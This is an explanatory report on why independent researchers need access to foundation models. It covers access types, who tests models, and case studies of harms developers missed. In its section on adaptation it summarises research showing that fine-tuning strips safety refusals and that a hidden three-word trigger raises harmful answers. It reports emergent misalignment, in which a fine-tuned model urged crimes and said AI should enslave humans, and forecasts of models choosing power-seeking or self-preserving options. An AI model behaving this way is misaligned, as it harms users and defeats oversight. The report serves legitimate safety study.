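# Independent researcher access to foundation models for finding harms that developers cannot foresee

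## What access to a foundation model means and why outsiders ask for it

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that one organization trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Familiar examples are the language models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but developers also build foundation models for images, proteins and robots. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Bommasani and Liang later explained the choice of word in *Reflections on Foundation Models* by saying that a foundation comes first, is unfinished on its own and can be bad, so people outside the company that laid it should be able to inspect it.

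Access to a foundation model means being able to inspect it for harms. This can range from sending the model questions and reading its answers to retraining it, examining its internal workings and learning how the developer made it. Outsiders ask for access mainly because a company that offers one model for many purposes cannot foresee every way the model will go wrong.

### From training to product

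Suppose a company trains a general language model, and a hospital, a school and a bank each use it. The company is the developer, which trains the model and decides who may use it. The other three are deployers, organizations that put an adapted model into service.

The developer first collects and cleans an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word of a passage, and after each error the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections. The process produces a final set of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

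The developer next refines the model. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Another is to reward the model during training for answers that human raters prefer. Developers usually alternate these techniques with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Up to this point, nobody has had to consider the specific places where the model might be used, such as a hospital, a school or a bank.

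Adaptation is any step that fits the model to a use, and the three deployers might do it differently. The hospital fine-tunes the model on old patient records so that it drafts discharge summaries. The school writes a standing instruction, or prompt, for the model to act as a mathematics tutor and give hints instead of answers, which requires no training. The bank connects the model to customers' accounts and to software that can block a card or open a loan application. This makes it an agent, a system that acts through tools with little human supervision. Each deployer may also add its own filters and rules. Patients, pupils and customers therefore deal with a system that contains a model. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that OpenAI has used in it.

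The deployers can reach the model in two ways. The school uses an API, an interface for other people's software, to send text to the developer's computers and receive text back, while the weights stay on those computers. The hospital downloads weights that the developer has published and runs the model on its own machines, where patient records can stay. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, so a tutor that runs through an API may use a slightly different model in March than it did in September.

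Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues pointed out that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model. If the foundation model understands Somali poorly, the discharge summary, the hint and the loan advice may all be poor. But adaptation can also remove a harm or create one. A filter may catch a model's abusive language before a pupil sees it. A tendency to round numbers, a small nuisance in a tutor, could be dangerous in a drug dose. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that people can reason more easily about a particular system with particular users than about a foundation model, which someone else may adapt for purposes its developer never considered. Often the developer doesn't know the hospital ward where its model is used, and the hospital doesn't know the model.

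### What an outsider can get access to

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues in May 2022, divides what a developer can share into direct assets, which let people use an existing model, and indirect assets, which let them build another model or understand how the developer built the existing one.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives women and men different advice about chest pain. With the most limited kind of direct access, the researcher sends a list of questions to the developer, whose staff run them and return the answers. The developer keeps close control, but its staff become a bottleneck, and the researcher cannot follow up a strange reply immediately. An API gives the researcher black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs but allows the researcher to put thousands of questions to the model and change them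 along the way. With white-box access, the researcher has the weights and can repeat a hospital's fine-tuning to see whether the difference grows, or study the activity inside the model while it answers. The developer can also host the weights on a machine it controls and let the researcher work there. An API and a hosted machine are both forms of structured access, which the developer can monitor and revoke.

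Indirect assets include the training data, the training code, a paper describing the training, and computing power for training new models. They help researchers learn why the model behaves as it does. For example, the medical texts in the training data might describe men's symptoms more fully than women's, and only someone who can search the data would find that out.

An access regime is the set of rules that determines who may examine a model, how deeply and on what conditions, and who decides. In 2022 each developer had its own. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project published models broadly. OpenAI offered the public an API but no weights, Microsoft offered an API to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers for their largest models. Openness still varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know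 little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally. It acknowledged that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but said that secrecy also makes independent study harder.

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models and hire other people to test them. Comparing independent research with these two arrangements makes it easier to see what independent researchers add.

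A developer's own staff carry out first-party testing. They have the deepest access and can change the model when they find a problem, but their employer has a launch date to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or approve a model early. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

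Contracted testing, which some writers call second-party, brings in outsiders on the developer's terms. OpenAI lists three forms of it: evaluations of particular dangers such as help with biological weapons, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own work. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model fail, examined its GPT-4o model before launch. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. But the developer chose them, and it usually keeps some control over what the public learns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

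Independent researchers study a model whose developer does not employ them, direct them or pay for their findings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists four benefits of independent research: many more people can take part, they bring knowledge that the company lacks, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly when a problem appears. Their knowledge matters in a setting such as a hospital, because developers of base models often lack knowledge of the settings in which others apply them (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025).

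An evaluator who isn't on a developer's payroll may still not be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) required that evaluators use their own judgment, publish without undue influence, and be able to run and repeat their tests and continue the work over time. One of their cases shows how far participation can fall short of that standard. In a 2025 exercise among government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main tests, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model itself. They added that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone.

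Some evaluators fall between these categories. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free model usage. OpenAI also describes some of the evaluations it arranges as "independent", which makes the categories harder to tell apart. The label is less informative than knowing who chose the question and whether the developer could have stopped the work or its publication.

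The outside researchers least constrained by developers often have the least access to their models. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they tend to use private contracts whose terms few people see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### The argument of 2022

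In the text that sorts the kinds of access, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich also argue briefly for granting it, in the following steps.

1. People can adapt a foundation model to myriad uses.
2. So no organization can fully anticipate all the risks (or all the benefits).
3. So researchers from diverse institutions, cultures, demographic groups, languages and disciplines must be able to examine the model critically.
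4. Broad release makes this examination easier, but it also allows someone to deploy the model without the necessary safeguards and cause harm, intentionally or not.

Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean research access, in which a developer makes models, data or code available to outside researchers. They expressly excluded the release of a product to customers. The bank's assistant may be open to a million account holders, but a researcher among them could learn only how that one system answers with its filters in place, and very little about the underlying model. Researchers can also usefully study a model that nobody should use with patients yet.

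The text does not derive any particular release policy from the four steps. It calls for developers and researchers to work out shared norms together, and proposes a review board for that purpose.

The argument's first premise, that foundation models have many uses, is empirical and needs little defense, since hospitals, schools and banks are ordinary examples. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that developers cannot foresee every harm. Read weakly, this is true of any product, so the argument needs the stronger claim that developers miss serious harms often enough to matter. The number of uses alone does not establish that claim, because many uses might produce only a modest number of kinds of harm. A developer can guess that its model will sometimes state falsehoods with confidence without picturing a hospital, a school or a bank, and this one guess covers much of what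 could go wrong in all three. The evidence would have to be cases in which a developer tested its model seriously and still missed something that came to light later. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers and deployers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, especially in settings nobody considered during development, but that statement appears in their background section and restates the premise without testing it.

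The third premise combines a factual claim with a value judgment. The factual claim, which also needs evidence, is that researchers who differ in these ways find different flaws, including some that the developer's staff would have missed. The value judgment, expressed by the word "must", is that finding these flaws is worth the expense and risk of access.

The argument from foresight supports examination by many kinds of people, but it does not show that some of them should be independent. A developer could hire a varied group itself. The GPT-4o testers spoke more languages than the members of most university departments, and if limited foresight were the only problem, a larger panel might go a long way toward solving it. The case for independence also needs an argument from incentives. Liang and colleagues do not include incentives in the four steps, but they warn elsewhere that the pressure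 to move quickly leads companies to underinvest in responsible AI. A panel that the developer selects, and whose findings it edits, remains exposed to that pressure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as critical to safety, which still leaves considerable room for disagreement about who the evaluators are and what they may see.

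The fourth premise makes empirical claims about both the benefit and the danger of deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that academics now broadly agree that deeper access permits more outside scrutiny, though their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of flaws found. The danger depends heavily on what the developer releases. A developer can close an API account but cannot recall published weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from a model they hold themselves. Liang and colleagues accepted that someone might judge the models of 2022 safe enough for fairly open release, but they were cautious because they were uncertain about later models. Developers can reduce the trade-off between scrutiny and safety by letting researchers study a model in depth on a secured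 machine without giving anyone a copy. However, the Singapore document notes that the secure arrangements in use still fall short of what is possible.

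## Why a developer cannot foresee every harm

The 2022 argument rests on the claim that no organization can fully anticipate a foundation model's risks. Developers miss harms for at least four reasons. People put a model to uses that its developer never tested. Deployers adapt the model, which changes how it behaves. Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to produce them. Others are easy to produce, but only someone who knows a particular setting well would think to try. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than others, and not all of them support the case for outside researchers.

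### Open-ended use

The maker of a machine that reads postcodes can list everything the machine should do and test it on many envelopes. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can make such a list for it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that whole areas of a model's ability can stay unknown until someone happens to type an input that draws on them. The group worked at Anthropic, which was training its own large language models.

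Part of a model's progress is predictable. When a developer increases a model's size, training data and computing power together, the model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, that the developer can calculate beforehand. Individual abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season. A developer could know roughly how good its next model would be on average without knowing what the model would be able to do. Those figures are old, but a single task is still a tiny part of the average, so performance on it can change suddenly while the average improves smoothly.

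To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, one group of researchers asked its own language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had built the models to do this, and the group thought no language model should. The researchers took descriptions of defendants from records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for risk. Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. The largest, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race.

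The experiment is good evidence that an ability can go unnoticed until someone prompts the model for it. It is weaker evidence that developers can't find such abilities themselves, because here the developer's own staff did the prompting. However, they could not try every possible prompt. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, so even an application with one apparent purpose may be able to do everything the underlying model can.

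In 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues distinguished intrinsic bias from extrinsic harm, which helps to separate what a developer can test from what it can't. An intrinsic bias is a property of the foundation model itself, such as a tendency to associate doctors with men. An extrinsic harm happens to people through a particular application, such as when a patient gets worse advice or an applicant is denied a loan. A developer can measure intrinsic bias in-house, but measuring extrinsic harm requires the application, its users and some record of what happened to them.

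An intrinsic bias does not reliably predict an extrinsic harm. A model that associates doctors with men might do no harm in a bank's card-blocking assistant but a good deal in a program that sorts medical school applications. The ratio of 2.21 in the recidivism experiment described a property of a model, which would have caused extrinsic harm only if a court had used its predictions. This partly answers the worry that many uses might produce only a few kinds of harm. The developer may well be able to name the kind of harm, but it usually can't tell from the model alone who would be hurt, how badly or how often, and it needs to know those things to decide what to fix first.

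### Changes that come with adaptation

Adaptation raises a harder problem, because it can give a model behavior that the original does not have. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning by customers affects the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They compiled 330 harmful requests from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, with 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the team calculated the share that received a 5.

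Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst grade for harmfulness. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% did. Even ten examples, which cost less than $0.20 to train on, were enough to make it answer nearly any harmful request. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of abuse and screened customers' training data, but its screening flagged none of the 100 examples.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the model then gave answers graded as most harmful to 31.8% of the harmful requests. Mixing in between 250 and 1,000 examples of safe behavior lowered the rate to around 20%, which was still higher than before fine-tuning. The same pattern appeared with Llama 2 and with other harmless datasets. Filtering the training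 data can't prevent this, because it contains nothing harmful to remove. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on old patient records could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because the discharge summaries might still look good.

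The grades measure how readily a model breaks a company's rules, not how much harm it does, and both models are long out of date. The best evidence on newer models concerns a stranger effect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly almost everywhere. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended that work.

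Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time. But it also recommended crimes to people who had asked for everyday advice, and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

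Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from their content.

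The models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned comply with harmful requests, while those trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests but give harmful answers to harmless questions. A deployer who tested a model trained on insecure code with the 330 prohibited requests might see few harmful answers and conclude that fine-tuning had done no damage.

Other researchers reproduced emergent misalignment during 2025. According to the review by Betley and colleagues, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and in models that reason at length before they answer. In most model families, it was more common in the larger models. That trend is a reason not to assume that the models of late 2026 are free of the effect,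 though the experiments did not include models released after 2025.

Researchers have partly explained this effect. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside a model, which it named a toxic persona. The fine-tuning had strengthened this pattern, which became active on questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training. That explanation is probably incomplete, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had no such training, although insecure code and misaligned answers were hard to tell apart in that experiment. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, summarizes a newer explanation, in which training drifts toward a general tendency to give harmful answers because that tendency is more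 stable and fits the training examples better than one confined to a single task.

An ordinary deployer, such as a hospital, will not train its model on sabotaged code. The medical advice experiments are closer to what a hospital might do, but another model wrote at least part of most of these datasets. When researchers trained a model on mistakes that people had written, it became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which staff would be more likely to notice. The OpenAI team also found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, so a few bad records in a large archive would probably not be enough to cause it.

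Still, nobody could have found either problem by testing the original model more. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was zero before the fine-tuning, and more questions would have revealed little about what 6,000 programming examples would do to it. A developer can fine-tune its own models and test the results, and since 2025 it has had good reason to, but it can't try every dataset that its customers hold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) concludes that original developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification. It adds that the companies making the modifications may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks themselves.

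### Rare failures

Suppose that a model fails once in every million conversations, and that its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations typical of real use. The chance that any one conversation goes well is 0.999999. The chance that all 10,000 go well is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.99, so the tests have only about a 1% chance of showing the failure even once. In general, if a failure has probability p, then n independent tests will reveal it with probability

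1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, a developer needs about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, that is about 3 million tests. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

A model that passes every test can therefore still fail many times a day once it is widely used. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that could mean up to about 30,000 failures daily.

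The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the failure appears only after a hospital fine-tunes the model, then p is zero for the original model and the formula gives zero for any n. Triggers cause a similar problem. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of the harmful requests, and on 63.3% when three nonsense words followed the request. A tester who didn't know the words would almost certainly never type them.

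Developers can learn more from a small test than the simple calculation suggests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A question that the model has refused once might get a harmful answer one time in 500, and the paper calls that chance the question's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but elicitation probabilities let researchers rank questions by risk even when the model has passed on all of them.

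The forecast uses the ten riskiest questions in the test. If q is a question's elicitation probability, the researchers give the question a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that among the riskiest questions the scores should follow a nearly straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten questions and then extend the line. To estimate the score of the riskiest of 90,000 questions from a test of only 900, for example, they set the share to 1 in 90,000 and solve for ψ.

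Jones and colleagues tried this with questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which makes a model seem safer than it is. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. A second experiment was closer to how deployers adapt a model with a prompt. The researchers gave one Claude model 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant. They then forecast the highest probability that any instruction would lead it to choose an option that increased its own power or kept it running. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points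 on average, though the test used artificial multiple-choice questions.

The method also helps when many questions each carry a small risk. If 10,000 questions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, no single question looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will get a harmful answer.

Developers can therefore roughly foresee some rare harms, but the forecasts apply only to behavior that someone has already described, because nobody can measure the elicitation probability of a failure that nobody has thought of. The forecasts also assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas a popular service may handle millions of times as many as its developer tested.

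Outside researchers are more likely to find a rare failure when they know where to look. Rarity alone is a poor argument for involving them. If 100 of them each held 1,000 random conversations with the model, together they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure, and the developer could easily run more tests than that. Suppose, however, that the failure arises only when people describe a certain medical condition, which comes up in one conversation in 10,000, and the model then fails one time in 100. The overall rate is still one in a million, but a nurse who works with such patients and tests only conversations about that condition would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

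### Missing knowledge of a setting

Researchers found a failure in Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, by testing it in an unusual setting. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the model on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes transcripts made by people. About half the hours of recordings came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest from people without it. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short segments through Whisper twice. They then read by hand the segments where the two results differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

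In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had invented entire phrases or sentences. The rest of the transcript was often excellent, which would have made the inventions easier to believe. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Elsewhere it invented names, family relationships and illnesses, and it added a message of thanks for watching to the end of part of the story of Cinderella. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages to be harmful. Some, for example, made a speaker sound violent or gave a false account of someone's health. The true number of inventions was probably higher, since the method missed any that were identical in both runs.

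Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the segments from people without it. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. About 41% of the running time of the aphasia recordings had no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other group, and longer silences made invented text more likely. The gap between the groups is modest, and a tester who knew nothing about aphasia might have found the flaw in any large set of recordings with long pauses and reliable transcripts. Knowing about aphasia gave the researchers a reason to try such recordings and to read the errors one at a time. None of them had aphasia, but four of the five spoke English as a second language and had seen transcription software make mistakes with their own accents.

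The standard measure of speech recognition, the word error rate, would have shown very little. It is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose 100 recordings contain 14 words each and one transcript gains a false sentence of ten words. The error rate rises by 10/1,400, or about 0.7 percentage points, exactly as it would if the model had misheard ten words scattered across the recordings. A doctor might guess a misheard word from its context, but a whole sentence that the patient never said is much harder to spot.

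*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million visits to doctors. The paper's own comparison of six commercial systems, based on transcripts from October 2023, found 56 confirmed cases of invented text, all from Whisper. Of these, 53 came from recordings of speakers with aphasia, who supplied only about 70% of the segments. The systems' ranking also varied by type of speaker. Measured by word error rate, Whisper was third best for people with one of the milder forms of aphasia and worst for people with the most severe form. A single average across speakers would have hidden this difference, just as an average across languages can hide one in which a model performs badly.

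When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper in late November. But later research has found the same weakness in recordings with no speech, where any text is an invention. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues got text from Whisper large-v3 on 86.88% of such recordings, and reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test that found a rate of 40.3% for the same model. These rates depend heavily on the choice of recordings, and none is comparable with the 1.4% for ordinary interviews.

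Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because five competing companies' services invented nothing on the 187 segments. But the comparison favored the competitors, since the segments had been chosen based on Whisper's failures. Newer systems from other companies do invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of a set of noise-only recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that other groups have trained speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so those models may have the same defects.

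### Harms that nobody predicted and harms that nobody looked for

When a company says it did not foresee a harm, it may have had no reason, given what people knew at the time, to run the test that would have revealed it, or it may have had a reason and not run the test. An outsider often can't tell which, but the cases above differ enough to be worth sorting on this basis.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest example of a harm that nobody predicted. Betley and colleagues write that it surprised even researchers in the field. Intelligibberish reports that AI safety experts, asked beforehand what narrow fine-tuning on flawed code would do, failed to predict the result. It would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for not testing whether this fine-tuning would make GPT-4o praise tyranny.

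Whisper belongs nearer the other end. OpenAI warned in the model card it published with Whisper that transcripts might include words nobody had spoken. Outsiders discovered how often this happened in these interviews, which speakers it affected more and how alarming the invented sentences could be. Their test used recordings and human transcripts that already existed, and it needed no new scientific idea. The rapid improvement in 2023 also suggests that OpenAI could have reduced the problem earlier if it had given it more attention.

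The weakening of safeguards by harmless data is harder to classify. Researchers had known for years that a neural network can forget earlier training when it learns something new, so someone might have guessed that safety training would suffer too. Qi and colleagues do not establish whether OpenAI had already checked for this. A harm's classification can also change over time. A company that opens a fine-tuning service now can no longer plausibly say, as it could have in 2023, that it did not expect ordinary data to weaken refusals.

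The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a developer had no reason to run a test, even a careful and well-meaning company benefits from having more people try more things. If it had a reason and did nothing, the problem is its priorities. A customer or regulator could then insist on the test, and an independent researcher is useful mainly because the company does not set their agenda.

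These cases support the stronger claim that the 2022 argument depends on, which is that developers sometimes miss serious problems even though they test their models. They do not show how often this happens, because researchers publish the failures they find and nobody has counted the harms that developers caught before release.

### What developers can learn from usage logs

A developer can search an enormous number of real conversations, while outsiders see almost none. One could object that a company with good logs doesn't need outsiders to tell it what is going wrong, and for rare failures this is a strong objection. A service with 100 million conversations a day reaches the 3 million needed to see a one-in-a-million failure in about 45 minutes. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build test sets from past usage and, during live use, watch the highest elicitation probability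 as a warning that a model is getting close to a failure.

A failure that appears in a log has already happened to someone. A small trial release limits the damage, but it may not resemble later use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers change their questions in response to a model and that users take models into new settings as the models become more capable. For example, developers can learn little from a year of homework-help logs about how the same model will behave in a pharmacy.

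Developers have no logs of some uses of their models. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends the developer no data. API customers can sometimes refuse to let the company store their data, as Koenecke and colleagues did with every service they tested.

Even a complete log records only what a model produced, not what happened next. A bank customer who gets poor loan advice may never find out, and so never complain. A Whisper transcript with an invented sentence looks like any other transcript, so someone has to listen to the recording to find the error. The developer's staff can automate part of the search, but they must first decide what to search for.

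Logs are most useful for counting a failure that someone has already described. Koenecke and colleagues could estimate how often Whisper invented text in one collection of interviews, but not in hospitals. A company that held the hospitals' recordings could have estimated the hospital rate by checking a sample.

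## Choosing who should examine a model: institutions, disciplines and languages

Knowing about aphasia helped researchers find Whisper's invented sentences. A direct test of the 2022 argument's broader claim, that different kinds of researchers find different flaws, would require giving the same model to a varied team and an equally skilled uniform one, then counting what each found. The evidence so far is less direct and consists of a large survey of who reports what, and cases where specific knowledge led researchers to a failure.

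### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers reported on their own models and on competitors' models.

The team scored these sources on seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85%. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party reports averaged 2.64.

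| Kind of impact | Release reports that omit it | Companies' average score at release | Average score, all sources | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 2.25 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 2.45 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 2.24 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 1.58 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 162 |
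| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 164 |
| Labor of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 |

Part of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from how the averages treat omissions. A release report got a zero for every kind of impact it left out, and these zeros make up about two-thirds of all the release scores. An outside study of bias, by contrast, was scored only on bias. By a rough calculation from the paper's counts, removing the zeros would raise the developers' average from 0.77 to about 1.8. That is still well below 2.64, so outsiders seem to explain their tests more fully, but much of the gap comes from impacts that developers don't report on at all.

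Ten interviews with people at for-profit and nonprofit developers help to explain the omissions. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation, and that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said of environmental reporting that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Reporting on environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown that they could do it. Developers chose not to look for most of these harms or not to publish what they found, which is a reason to want examiners from other institutions even for harms that developers can foresee.

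Outside examiners, however many there are, can't learn some facts about a model unless the developer discloses them. They can test it for bias, but they can't tell from its answers where the training data came from, how many people labeled it and in which countries, or how much computing power the training used. To estimate emissions, they also need to know where the data center is, because electricity is cleaner in some places than in others. One interviewee complained that some computing suppliers would not even reveal a zip code.

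The survey measures how fully people report their tests, not how many harms they found or whether the tests were sound, so a detailed account of a poor test could score a 3. It leaves out models fine-tuned for a particular use, such as a hospital's, although many harms arise in such models. It compares outsiders with developers but does not compare varied groups of outsiders with uniform ones. The counts suggest that outsiders tend to concentrate on the same topics and models. More than half of the third-party results concern sensitive content, and most of the outside attention goes to American models, followed by Chinese ones.

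### Methods from dermatology and linguistics

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, shows what another discipline can add. These programs were single-purpose products, not foundation models, but their makers had the same difficulty deciding whom to test them on.

The two researchers sorted faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. If women were half of the remaining 13.8% in the second collection, misclassifying a third of them would add only about 2.3 percentage points to a program's overall error rate.

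Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They ran it through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Anyone could have downloaded the photographs, so the advance was to borrow a skin-type scale from outside the field and to analyze sex and skin type together. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so even this outside audit had an author employed by one of the companies it examined.

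A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) checked whether the companies had improved. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37% and 22.50% respectively.

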